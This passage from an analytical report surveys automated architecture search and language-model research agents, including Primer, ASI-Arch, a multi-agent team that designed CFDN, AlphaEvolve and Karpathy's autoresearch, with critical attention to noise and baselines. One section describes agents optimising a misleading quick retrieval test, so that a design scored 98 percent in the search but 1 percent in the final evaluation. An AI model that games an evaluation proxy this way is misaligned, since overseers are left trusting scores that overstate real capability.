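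Evolution gave similar results with a simpler method. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) keeps a population of 100 trained networks. The program picks 25 at random, copies the best of them with one random change, trains the copy and deletes the oldest network in the population. Deleting the oldest instead of the worst removes networks that scored well only by luck, so a design survives only if its copies also train well.

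This search trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs in about a week. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the resulting network classified 82.8 percent of images correctly, while the best hand-designed network in the comparison reached 81.5 percent. An enlarged version reached 83.9 percent. This was a success for automated search, although people fixed the overall layout beforehand and chose the final size.

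*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) used evolutionary search to find an architecture for translation. The researchers seeded the starting population with the transformer and gave more training time to candidates that did well early. The resulting model matched the translation quality of the large version of the original transformer while using 37.6 percent fewer parameters.

### Primer

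*Primer* (So et al., 2021) is the search most relevant to today's language models. It used evolutionary search to rewrite the transformer's code with basic operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Each candidate was scored by its perplexity after a fixed amount of training time, so a change that doubled the time per step could still win if it cut the number of steps needed to a third.

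The search by So and colleagues tried about 25,000 candidates. Training each one for the full 24 hours would have taken 600,000 hours on Google's TPU chips. They cut the average to 1.1 hours per candidate, or about 27,500 hours in total, by dropping the weaker half of the candidates at several checkpoints and stopping the rest after seven hours.

Two changes accounted for most of the improvement:

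- **Squared ReLU.** The original MLP sets negative numbers to zero. Primer also squares the positive ones, so −2, 0.5 and 3 become 0, 0.25 and 9.
- **A short convolution in attention.** Each number in a query, key or value vector becomes a weighted sum of itself and the corresponding numbers for the two previous tokens.

In the main result, Primer needed 4.2 times less compute than the original design of T5, a Google language model. But So and colleagues also tested a stronger baseline, with a gated MLP and other improvements that people had already found. All three models had about 537 million parameters.

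| Model | TPU hours to reach a perplexity of 13.25 | TPU hours to reach 12.69 |
|---|---|---|
| Original T5 design | 15,700 | not reached |
| Design with hand-found improvements | 4,600 | 16,500 |
| Primer | 3,800 | 8,300 |

At a perplexity of 13.25, the hand-found improvements cut compute by a factor of 3.4, and Primer cut it by a further factor of 1.2. At 12.69, Primer cut compute by a factor of 2 relative to the stronger baseline. The gain grows because a model of fixed size improves ever more slowly, so the baseline needs much more training to catch up. Researchers could exaggerate such a gain by training the baseline for too long, as So and colleagues point out.

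With the best model size for each compute budget, the scaling curves were roughly parallel, so Primer's gain was about the same at every budget. That gain is comparable to those from the single improvements since 2017 that Gundlach and colleagues measured, and far smaller than the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers. The search saved more compute than it used, since one long training run with Primer instead of the stronger baseline saved 8,200 hours on newer chips.

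People also had to decide which of the changes to keep. The evolved program multiplied some values by −1.12 for no apparent benefit, and it shared parameters between queries and keys, which generally made the model worse. Another change worked only for texts of a fixed length. After testing the changes separately, So and colleagues recommended only the squared ReLU and the convolution for general use.

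### Lion, and what developers still use

Automated search can also find training methods. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Chen, Liang and colleagues at Google started an evolutionary search from AdamW, the standard optimizer, and found Lion. AdamW stores two running averages for every parameter, while Lion stores one and uses only its sign. Apart from weight decay, every parameter therefore moves up or down by the same amount, whether its average is 0.001 or 5.

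Here too, people cleaned up the result. The evolved program contained lines with no useful effect, and it found a number's sign by dividing the number by the square root of its square. Lion needs less memory than AdamW, and its developers reported large savings for some image models. For language models, they found it similar to AdamW or somewhat better. MosaicML trained its MPT-7B language model with Lion in 2023, but Lion did not become the standard.

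The squared ReLU has lasted better. NVIDIA's Nemotron models and nanochat both use it. Many linear attention layers, including Gated DeltaNet and KDA, also apply short convolutions to queries, keys and values, though their designers may have got the idea elsewhere. Evolution is still a common search method. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses Real and colleagues' version by default.

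### Random search as a control

A search method is useful only if it finds better networks than random choice does. Early papers rarely tested this properly. ENAS and DARTS, two leading methods that use weight sharing, were compared with one and eight random networks respectively in tests on Penn Treebank. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing as DARTS, which was enough to try over 300 networks with early stopping. They also combined random search with weight sharing. All the searches in this table chose recurrent cells from the same or a comparable space:

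| Method | Perplexity on Penn Treebank |
|---|---|
| DARTS | 55.7 |
| ENAS | 56.3 as published, 58.6 when others retrained its design |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5, or 56.5 with different random seeds |
| Hand-designed LSTM with an improved output layer | 54.4 |

Two runs of the same random search differed by more than its lead over DARTS, so the table doesn't show which method is best, only that a complicated method brought little or no benefit here. The hand-designed LSTM did better than all of them, though its improved output layer would probably have helped the others too. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent NAS papers and found that none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

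*Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) compared each method's choice with an even weaker baseline, a single random network, and repeated the test with different seeds. On Penn Treebank, random networks had an average perplexity of 60.1, while ENAS averaged 59.9, DARTS 60.6 and a third method, NAO, 62.0. On CIFAR-10, all three methods beat the random networks, but by at most about 0.4 percentage points.

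Weight sharing was part of the problem. Yu and colleagues trained every network in a small search space from scratch and compared the true ranking with the one from shared weights. For recurrent networks, the two rankings were unrelated. For image networks, the correlation was 0.195, so the shared-weight ranking put about 60 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent by chance. Without weight sharing, the search methods clearly beat random choice on images, so better scoring can make a seemingly useless search method work.

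### Why good search spaces make search look good

The other explanation is that nearly every network in these search spaces was good. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) trained 214 random networks from the DARTS search space. The networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 96.18 to 97.56 percent. Even a perfect search method could have gained only about half a point over their average.

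Yang and colleagues then replaced some of the space's operations with ones they expected to be worse. Average accuracy changed by 0.18 points, so the hand-designed layout probably mattered more than the operations the program chose between. Changes to the training recipe, such as altering the training images and training for longer, made a difference of over 3 points. Yang and colleagues also tested eight search methods on five sets of images. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the method's networks were worse on average than random ones.

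When researchers reported 97 percent accuracy for a network found by search, the result was mostly due to the quality of the search space and the training recipe. People had built both from years of experience with image networks, and they already knew which filters worked, how to connect layers and where to shrink the image. The search program determined only the last few choices, most of which had little effect on accuracy.

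Some search methods do beat random search. Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each under the same conditions, and random search did worst. In another well-studied space, *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that the best of 2,000 random networks averaged 93.66 percent accuracy, while the best network in the space had 94.18 percent. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of 1,000 papers, notes that random search does well mainly in highly engineered spaces.

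In Primer's wide search space, by contrast, So and colleagues found that 78 percent of random programs as long as the transformer's couldn't train for more than five minutes before their numbers became unstable. Random search would have been hopeless there, and so was evolution when it started from random programs. The search had to start from copies of the transformer, divided into parts that people recognized, such as attention and normalization. People therefore supplied their knowledge through the starting point, rather than through the list of options as in a narrow space.

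### How people found attention and the transformer

In 2014, translation networks encoded a sentence as one vector of fixed size, which couldn't hold long sentences well, and generated the translation from that vector. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the network draw on the whole source sentence for every word it wrote, using a softmax to weight each position. In an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2024, Bahdanau recalled that he was partly inspired by translation exercises at school, during which his eyes had moved back and forth between the two texts. He had considered more rigid schemes first, but the softmax method worked on the first try.

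These networks still had recurrent layers, which Vaswani and colleagues removed in 2017 to make better use of parallel chips. They kept attention and added information about each word's position. Training their larger model took three and a half days on eight GPUs, or 28 GPU-days, compared with about 20,000 GPU-days for Zoph and Le's search. The 28 GPU-days don't include the experiments that led to the final design.

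A note in the paper credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrence with attention, and Niki Parmar with testing "countless model variants". The number of heads also came from trial and error. One head was clearly worse than eight, but too many heads also hurt performance.

Gated MLPs, now standard in large language models, came almost entirely from trial and error. Noam Shazeer, another of the transformer's inventors, tried several kinds of gate in 2020 and found that they lowered the loss, but did not explain why.

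Primer's search later found a close relative of this design, the squared ReLU. One of Shazeer's versions multiplies Ux by max(Vx, 0), where U and V are learned matrices. If U and V are equal, the product is the squared ReLU of Ux. For improvements of this size, a person trying formulas seems to do much the same work as an evolutionary program.

### Was the transformer a product of insight or of trial?

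The argument for human creativity is much stronger for the transformer than for gated MLPs. An evolutionary program given the translation networks of 2016 could easily have deleted the recurrent layer. But the network would then have had almost no information about word order, so its score would probably have dropped and the program would have discarded the change. Deleting the layer helps only when combined with other changes, such as adding position information and enough attention layers to take over its work. Vaswani and colleagues made all these changes together because they wanted a network that ran in parallel.

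People also chose how each search scored its designs, and that choice mattered. Zoph and Le's program trained every recurrent cell for the same number of passes over the text, however long that took. A design that trained much faster would not have scored any higher for it, so the program could have missed the transformer's main advantage even if its search space had included the transformer. Primer's search used a fixed training time, which would have rewarded that speed.

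Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, expects ideas of this kind to matter more again. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and predicted another age of research. He thinks training at a hundred times today's scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do. His view deserves some weight because he worked on several of the field's main advances. But his company depends on research ideas that it keeps secret, and he gave no evidence that people, rather than AI, will find the next big idea.

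The opposing view is that histories of invention make insight look more reliable than it is. People retell Bahdanau's story because his idea worked, and mostly forget equally plausible ideas that failed. Most of the 19 transformer changes that Zhao and colleagues tested came with a sensible argument, but only two clearly helped at the smaller size. If thousands of researchers each try a few ideas and everyone adopts the ones that work, the field behaves a lot like an evolutionary search, even if every researcher thinks carefully.

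This explains the small improvements well, but it doesn't fully explain the transformer. Trial and selection can only choose among proposed ideas, and people proposed far better ones than random changes to code would have. They knew why recurrence was slow and what attention could already do, so they could make several changes at once that would have failed separately. The early search programs lacked this knowledge and couldn't check whether their search space or score was a good one.

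Those programs had that limit, but automated search in general may not. AutoML-Zero, a 2020 Google project, started from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered small neural networks and the standard way of training them, but only on tiny tasks. Language models can propose code without being restricted to a list of options, and they are trained on research that explains why earlier designs failed, so they could supply some of what people had to in these searches.

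## Have language-model agents discovered better architectures?

Language-model agents have designed linear attention layers that perform slightly better than the layers the agents started from. The gains are about as large as those from one human-designed layer to the next, and part of the published gain disappears on new tests. These projects were not looking for a replacement for the transformer and did not find one.

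### How ASI-Arch works

A research agent is a language model that proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment and uses the result to choose the next experiment. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system of such agents. Its task was to improve DeltaNet, the linear attention layer that introduced the delta rule.

Each round begins with the 50 best designs so far. The software randomly picks one of the top ten as a parent and adds four lower-ranked designs as examples. An agent then proposes a change to the parent and writes the code for it. The same agent does both because a separate programming model wouldn't have the reasoning behind a design and could easily write code that doesn't match it.

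Before training starts, another model compares the idea with the five most similar earlier ones and sends repeats back. A second check looks for code that is too slow on long texts or that lets a token use information from later tokens. A network that uses later tokens has an excellent loss although it has learned very little.

The system then trains a network with about 20 million parameters on a billion tokens, which takes five to six GPU-hours. If the program crashes, the agent reads the error log and repairs its own code. The system also stops runs that take two or three times as long as the others.

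Each trained design gets a fitness score, which is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1. One depends on the loss and one on test accuracy, both relative to DeltaNet. The third is another language model's rating of qualities such as novelty and complexity. That model's instructions set DeltaNet at 5 out of 10 and Gated DeltaNet, a layer that people designed in 2024, at the maximum of 10.

Finally, an analyst agent compares the design with its parent and siblings to work out which change helped. It uses this diagnosis to search a library of ideas from nearly 100 papers on linear attention. A database stores the results for later rounds.

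### From 1,773 experiments to five finalists

ASI-Arch ran 1,773 of these small experiments in about 10,000 GPU-hours. In 1,350 of them, the new design beat DeltaNet on both loss and test accuracy. This high success rate suggests that DeltaNet was easy to beat, though most of the designs were modified from earlier ones that already beat it. After removing designs that were too complex, the team retrained about 400 with 340 million parameters, which took another 10,000 GPU-hours. It counted 106 of these as better than the best existing layers. The whole search took about 830 GPU-days, less than a twentieth of what Zoph and Le's search took on much older chips.

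The first version's abstract calls ASI-Arch the "first demonstration of Artificial Superintelligence for AI research", and the title compares it to AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the strongest human players of the board game Go in 2016 with moves that experts hadn't expected. ASI-Arch's five finalists, by contrast, had to beat three existing linear layers. All the models in this table have 340 million parameters and were trained on 15 billion tokens. BoolQ is a test of yes-or-no questions.

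| Layer | Average accuracy, eight tests | Average without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 46.5% | 45.7% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 47.3% | 45.5% |
| Mamba-2 | 47.8% | 46.2% |
| Weakest finalist | 48.2% | 46.4% |
| Best finalist | 48.5% | 46.8% |

The best finalist leads DeltaNet by 1.97 points, but more than half of that comes from BoolQ, where DeltaNet did unusually badly. Its lead over Mamba-2 is 0.67 points. The comparison also gives every model the same number of tokens but not the same compute, so it doesn't penalize designs whose extra parts need more compute.

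*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) also reports an architecture search with 1,773 rounds, 1,350 candidates and 105 designs that beat DeltaNet. Five of the researchers had worked on ASI-Arch. The revised version of ASI-Arch also reports 105 designs, and both projects drew their library of ideas from the same number of papers. This is almost certainly the same experiment, so it doesn't confirm ASI-Arch's result.

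Xu and colleagues report that the best design scores 0.97 points above DeltaNet, while Mamba-2 scores 0.34 points above it. They describe this as nearly three times the gain from recent human work. But in the first version's tests, the gains over DeltaNet are 1.97 and 1.30, a ratio of 1.5. The ratio is unstable because it divides one small difference by another. The best design's lead over Mamba-2 is a better summary, and it is about two thirds of a point in both papers.

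### How much of the gain could be luck?

Picking the best of many scores exaggerates how good the winner is. Suppose a search tries many designs that are all as good as the baseline, so their measured averages differ only by random noise. The top-scoring design's expected lead over the baseline is the standard deviation of the noise multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the number of designs. For normally distributed noise, this factor is 1.16 for 5 designs, 2.97 for 400 and 3.40 for 1,773.

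For Zhao and colleagues' transformer, the standard deviation between random seeds was 0.2 points. They used more tests and larger models than ASI-Arch, so the noise in its results could easily be greater. The table therefore also shows an assumed standard deviation of 0.5 points.

| Equally good designs | Expected lead of the best, noise of 0.2 points | Expected lead of the best, noise of 0.5 points |
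|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| 63 | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| 400 | 0.59 | 1.48 |
| 1,773 | 0.68 | 1.70 |

The team retrained the five finalists on 15 times as much text, which gave each a new draw of training noise. If it had instead reported the best score from the first round, noise alone could have produced a lead as large as the published one. The final result is still inflated only by the choice of the best among five, by perhaps 0.2 to 0.6 points.

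All five finalists clearly beat DeltaNet, so luck in training is unlikely to explain their lead unless DeltaNet's own run was very unlucky. Their lead over Mamba-2 is less certain. They average 0.47 points above it, and the standard deviation of this difference is 0.22 points if the noise in a single run is 0.2, or 0.55 if it is 0.5. The lead would be fairly convincing at the lower noise level but could easily be due to chance at the higher one. A few more runs of Mamba-2 with different seeds would settle this.

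The small first-round tests were much noisier. They used only 500 questions from each benchmark, which gives the average of seven benchmarks a sampling error of about 0.8 points. Some of this error cancels out if every design is tested on the same questions. The design with the highest small-scale score led Gated DeltaNet by 4.1 points at 20 million parameters but by 1.3 at 340 million, slightly less than the selected designs' average lead. The best design at 340 million had led by only 0.4 points at 20 million.

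Across the roughly 100 selected designs, the correlation between test gains at the two sizes is −0.05. Selecting only designs that passed both rounds weakens any correlation, but small-scale accuracy was still of little use for ranking these designs.

Training loss was a better predictor. The half of the designs with the lowest loss at the small size beat Gated DeltaNet's loss by an average of 0.057 at the larger size, compared with 0.043 for the other half. But the average advantage across both halves shrank from 0.16 at the small size to 0.05 at the larger one. One possible reason is that the team removed designs with too many parameters only after the first round, and extra parameters help a tiny network more than a larger one.

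### New tasks and stronger baselines

Using the same tests to select a design and to make the final comparison biases the result, even after retraining, because a design can suit those particular questions without being better in general. The revised version of the ASI-Arch paper therefore includes held-out tests, which played no part in the search, and models with 1.3 billion parameters. At that size, the best design led DeltaNet by 1.52 points on the tests used in development but by only 0.25 points on the held-out tests.

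Some of the held-out tests may have been too hard for models of this size to show any difference, but 0.25 points is still the better estimate of how much the design would help on a new task. That gain is far short of an AlphaGo moment and close to the noise that Zhao and colleagues measured for a single model.

The revised version also tests transfer to three other types of linear layer, again at 340 million parameters. The two stronger baselines improved least, with Mamba-2 gaining 0.35 points and HGRN2 gaining 0.14. GLA, the weakest of the three, gained 2.05 but still scored slightly below the unmodified Mamba-2.

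ASI-Arch also claims a "scaling law for scientific discovery" because the number of designs that beat the existing layers rose linearly with computing time. This is weak evidence that discoveries scale with compute. If every new design has the same chance of beating a fixed baseline, the count rises linearly even if the best design never improves.

The best score over time is a better measure. Yixiu Liu and colleagues reran the search twice with a newer language model, for 120 designs each time. The best scores were similar, 2.52 and 2.43 out of 3, but in the first rerun the best score did not improve between the 20th and 100th designs. The reruns show that the search behaves consistently, but they don't test whether the original designs are better. A language model also still assigns a third of the score.

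Later research provides a rough test of how useful the designs were. Yujian Liu and colleagues, who are independent of the ASI-Arch team, cite ASI-Arch in their October 2026 study of agents, but their baselines are Gated DeltaNet, KDA and GDN2, all designed by people. Gated DeltaNet had already surpassed DeltaNet when ASI-Arch began, and a design that barely beats DeltaNet on new tasks would probably lose to GDN2.

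### A team of sixteen agents

Yujian Liu and colleagues asked 16 agents to improve GDN2, which gates erasing and writing separately. All 16 use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but each starts with a profile of about 2,000 words on a different field, such as Bayesian filtering, streaming algorithms or memory caches. Each agent keeps private notes and can read a shared record of proposals and results.

The team had only 80 turns, of which 63 produced a design that it could evaluate. On each turn, one agent proposed a change, two other models reviewed it, and the first agent revised it. A separate agent then wrote the code. The software trained the design if it passed the checks, one of which was that each training step take at most 1.2 times as long as GDN2's. The first agent then wrote down what it had learned.

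After everyone has had one turn, a formula chooses who goes next:

priority = average reward + 0.25 × √(ln(all turns) / this agent's turns)

An agent earns a reward by beating the team's best design so far. Suppose that after 40 turns, one agent has taken eight turns with an average reward of 0.05, while another has taken two and earned no reward. Their priorities are 0.22 and 0.34, so the less-tested agent goes next. The real formula also gradually reduces the weight of older turns.

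Each candidate had about 150 million parameters and took 1.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, over a hundred times as much as one of ASI-Arch's small runs. The team therefore tested far fewer ideas, each much more thoroughly. The whole search still took about as much compute as training one of the 1.3-billion-parameter models in the final comparison.

### What the team found

The best design, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), adds one vector to the matrix in which GDN2 stores its memory. If everyone has a room on the third floor, for example, the vector could store the 300 that all the room numbers share, and the matrix would need to store only the differences. When a stored value is wrong, CFDN corrects the vector first, then updates the matrix to correct the remaining error. This adds about 0.01 percent to the computation.

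Four agents contributed to the design. One added the vector, and another let the network learn the reference point from which the matrix measures differences. An agent with a background in adaptive filtering rescaled the corrections. The next version updated the matrix before the vector, which improved text prediction but made retrieval and common-sense reasoning worse. Another agent used that result to argue for the opposite order, and the version with that order became CFDN. Older search programs mutated designs at random and couldn't use the reason for a failure to choose the next change.

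| | GDN2, 150 million | CFDN, 150 million | GDN2, 1.3 billion | CFDN, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense reasoning, eight tests | 43.6% | 43.3% | 52.7% | 54.5% |
| Retrieval from synthetic text | 25.8% | 29.8% | 66.9% | 67.3% |
| Retrieval from real documents | not tested | not tested | 32.5% | 33.4% |

This comparison is fairer than ASI-Arch's. The baseline is recent, and every model has the same compute budget, so models whose layers need more compute train on less text. The team also took only one design from the search to 1.3 billion parameters, so it couldn't test several at that size and report the luckiest result. But the team trained each model only once.

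The improvement in perplexity is the most useful number here because it averages over every word of the test text. With the scaling exponent from *Kimi Linear*, it corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.14 over GDN2. The conversion is rough because that exponent comes from other models and data.

The other gains are less consistent. On the 14 synthetic retrieval tests at 1.3 billion parameters, CFDN beat GDN2 on six, lost on six and tied on two. BoolQ again accounts for a large share of the gain in common-sense reasoning, 0.8 of the 1.9 points.

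Such rankings depend on the experiment. In NVIDIA's tests at this size, GDN2's WikiText perplexity was 0.91 lower than KDA's. In this comparison, both layers score 16.05, perhaps because GDN2 was trained on 12 percent fewer tokens to match KDA's compute. CFDN's lead of 0.31 is smaller than the 0.91 shift between experiments, so another team would have to repeat the comparison before anyone could rely on it.

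### How the search score misled the agents

The 150-million-parameter search shows that automated research can fail by finding designs that improve a quick test much more than the final evaluation. To save time, the search tested retrieval by giving the network the first token of the hidden answer and checking whether it could predict each later token when given the correct tokens before it. CFDN raised the average on this test from 28.9 to 50.0 percent. In the final evaluation, where networks had to write the whole answer themselves, the average rose only from 25.8 to 29.8 percent.

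The simplest retrieval task shows the problem clearly. With 4,000 tokens of text, CFDN scored 98 percent during the search but 1 percent in the final evaluation, while GDN2 scored 25 and 19 percent. The agents had found a network that could continue an answer but couldn't start one. This weakness didn't last, since CFDN scored nearly 100 percent on the task at 1.3 billion parameters, but the search couldn't have revealed that. Retrieval was one of three parts of the search score, and CFDN's accuracy in common-sense reasoning rose by only 0.15 points during the search, so the misleading retrieval test probably contributed a lot to CFDN's win.

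A narrower score would have caused other problems. The team ran a second search that rewarded only text prediction. The winning architecture predicted the last word of a passage much better than CFDN (perplexity of 46.4 versus 52.3), but did worse on average at both common-sense reasoning and synthetic retrieval.

### Which kinds of organization helped?

Yujian Liu and colleagues repeated the search without the profiles, without the private notes, and with turns in a fixed order. GDN2 has a search score of 0 by definition.

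| Team | Best search score | Designs evaluated | Revisions that beat the design they were based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full team | 1.04 | 63 | 9 of 41 |
| No profiles | 0.54 | 67 | 12 of 42 |
| No private notes | 0.56 | 65 | 5 of 32 |
| Fixed order of turns | 0.76 | 68 | 15 of 46 |

The full team found the best design late, on turn 68, while the team without profiles stopped improving after turn 22. This fits the view that copies of one language model soon run out of different ideas and that varied backgrounds help them keep finding new ones.

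But each type of team ran only one search, and the comparison depends entirely on each team's single best design. The ranking is different in the last column, where a third of revisions succeeded when agents took turns in a fixed order, compared with 22 percent for the full team. The retrieval test that exaggerated CFDN's quality also contributed to all of these scores. Private notes have the most consistent support, since the team without them did badly on both measures. Establishing the value of the other two features would require several repeats of each search.

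### Combining agents with older search methods

Agents could also design a search space and leave the searching to an ordinary program. Jeong and colleagues tested this with AgentNAS, which uses the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model first proposes complete networks and learns from their results. It then divides the best network into up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each, which allows about 10¹⁸ combinations. An evolutionary program tries up to 160 of them.

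AgentNAS addresses the main weakness of earlier neural architecture search (NAS), which required people to build the search space. It beat the best published result on 11 of 17 tasks, including image classification, audio tagging and the diagnosis of heart recordings. The language model's own network beat the best published result on 10 tasks before any evolutionary search. On a task with spherical images, the search reduced that network's error rate from 45.1 percent to 38.7 percent.

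The language model improved its designs quickly and then stopped making progress, while the evolutionary program could still find better combinations. A language model tends to propose complete, sensible networks and doesn't systematically test how the parts interact. An evolutionary program can test these interactions, but only within a limited set of options.

On two tasks, AgentNAS's evolutionary search ended with a worse network than the one it started from. On four of the seven tasks where the language model had no information about what the data represented, older NAS methods did better. Without extra instructions, the model sometimes cut a network into such small pieces that the search became unstable, and some weaker language models couldn't build a usable search space at all. The main results come from one run per task. None of the 17 tasks involves training a large language model,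 so the method's value for improving transformers is unknown.

### Are the designs new?

ASI-Arch's finalists mostly recombine known parts. They keep the delta rule, add parallel branches such as short and long convolutions or a direct copy of the input, and use gates to control how much each branch contributes. One finalist first chooses between local and distant information, then between finer options. Another gives each branch an independent gate, so strengthening one branch doesn't weaken the others. About 90 percent of the names the agents gave their designs contain some form of "gate", "router" or "fusion".

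CFDN is a more focused change, but its main idea also has a precedent. The added vector resembles the intercept in linear regression, the constant added to every prediction. Another 2026 paper had already added an intercept to a related type of attention. The agents' contribution was to combine the intercept with GDN2's gates, rescale the corrections and find a good order for the updates.

Human researchers work in much the same way. Gated DeltaNet combined two existing ideas, KDA split one forgetting factor into many, and GDN2 split one gate into two. By that standard, the Astra agents did what a competent specialist in linear attention does, using modest compute. If their result holds up, agents can already make improvements of this size.

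People still chose what each search could change, as well as the baselines and the tests. ASI-Arch's instructions forbid full softmax attention and fix the network width and the number of heads. The Astra agents could change only the recurrent layer, while the depth, the MLPs and the optimizer stayed the same. Neither search could have produced a hybrid with full attention, and neither compared its winner with a transformer.

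People have begun to hand some of this work to language models. AgentNAS lets a language model build the search space. In a test of ASI-Arch, GPT-5.5 assembled the library of ideas from the literature, and the search reached a best score of 2.55, slightly better than the 2.52 it reached with the library people had assembled.

The scoring rules are harder to delegate to agents, because someone has to decide which results to believe. ASI-Arch discards any design whose loss is more than 10 percent below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the answers must be leaking into the network's input. This is a sensible way to catch errors, but it would also discard a real improvement of that size.

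## How much faster can AI make the training of an unchanged architecture?

The agents in the previous section redesigned a layer of the network. Agents can also speed up training without changing the architecture, either by rewriting low-level code or by finding better training settings. The results so far range from a 1 percent saving on Google's Gemini models to a 52-fold speedup of a small test program. The range is wide mainly because the starting code varied greatly in how much it could be improved.

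### AlphaEvolve's loop

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs and uses language models to write the mutations. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain, an engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs the program and returns a score. The software then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
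2. It puts these programs, their scores and any background material into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes edits to the parent. In the 2025 version, a small, fast Gemini model wrote most of the proposals and a larger one added occasional better ones.
4. The evaluation function scores the edited program, which then joins the database.

Programs first go through tests that take little compute, which filter out most bad ones before the full evaluation. The method works only where a computer can score the result. Speed is ideal because a computer can time a program and compare its output with the original's. In ASI-Arch, by contrast, a third of the score came from a language model's rating.

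### How a 23 percent speedup becomes 1 percent

Google used AlphaEvolve on a kernel that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. A chip's fastest memory can't hold two large matrices, so the kernel cuts them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on details of the chip, and Google's experts had written a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule by tuning candidates on half of the matrix shapes that Google's engineers had used. Novikov and colleagues kept the other half for testing.

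The new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. Amdahl's law explains the difference. If one part of a program takes a share f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then

share of total time saved = f × (1 − 1/s)

Running 1.23 times as fast, the kernel takes about 19 percent less time. For this to cut total training time by 1 percent, the kernel must originally have taken up about 5.3 percent of it, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that much.

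| Speedup of one part | Total time saved if the part takes 5.3% of it | Total time saved if the part takes half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.23 times | 1.0% | 9% |
| 2 times | 2.7% | 25% |
| 52 times | 5.2% | 49% |
| Unlimited | 5.3% | 50% |

A 1% saving is still worthwhile, since it would amount to about 27,000 chip-hours on a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's. The search also took days, while the same work usually takes experts weeks according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), or months according to the technical paper.

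AlphaEvolve's other results from 2025 did less for training. It made a Flash Attention kernel 32 percent faster, but the kernel was for a model already in use. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7 percent of the computing capacity in Google's data centers. Finally, it removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's TPU chips, though Google's ordinary design software independently made the same saving.

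Google DeepMind's update *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next TPUs and reports that one of its circuits has gone into the chips. It gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. Two customers report much larger training gains than Gemini's 1 percent. Schrödinger, which makes drug discovery software, sped up the training of its models of molecular forces about fourfold. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers and improved the model's quality.

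*Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes a testimonial in which Klarna's engineers give more detail. They say the system tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and found "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried", so the network itself may have changed. The testimonial is also a customer's statement in an advertisement, and it doesn't describe the original code. Experts had probably worked much less on Klarna's pipeline than on Google's kernel, which would make a doubling far easier.

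### Why 52 times faster isn't 52 times at the frontier

Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

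Speedups multiply, so a 52-fold speedup is almost as much as three fourfold speedups in a row, which would give 64. A person would probably need far more than three times as long to achieve this as to achieve one fourfold speedup, because the easy improvements run out. The test is therefore good evidence that agents have become better than skilled people at this kind of engineering, at least over a single working day. However, the test covers only one task, and the company that ran it was testing its own products.

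Anthropic warns in a footnote that the figure is not a real-world training speedup, because it depends on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement. If the arithmetic stays the same, a program can become 52 times as fast only if it started at less than 2 percent of the chip's peak speed. Several of the large training runs described earlier already use about 21 percent of their chips' 8-bit peak, so better code for the same arithmetic could make them at most five times as fast.

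Amdahl's law makes such a speedup even less likely on a large run. An agent can make a whole program 52 times as fast only if the parts it doesn't speed up together took less than 2 percent of the original time. It can rewrite almost all of a small program, but better code can't speed up the links between the thousands of chips in a large run.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

Better settings in the training recipe also speed up training, because the model needs fewer steps to reach the same quality. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy tested how well an agent could find such settings for nanochat, his low-cost project to match GPT-2. He called the system autoresearch. The agent edits the training script, trains a small model for up to five minutes and checks the model's loss on new text. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the change and builds on it in the next experiment. Otherwise it undoes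 the change.

The agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and kept about 20 changes, Fortune (2026) reports. It found these on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then applied all of them to a 24-layer model. The time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). That is 11 percent less time, or 1.12 times the speed.

If the 20 changes contributed equally, each made training only about 0.6 percent faster. With gains that small and 700 attempts, some changes probably passed the five-minute test by luck. Testing all of them together on a larger model was a good safeguard, because changes that passed only by luck would probably not help there.

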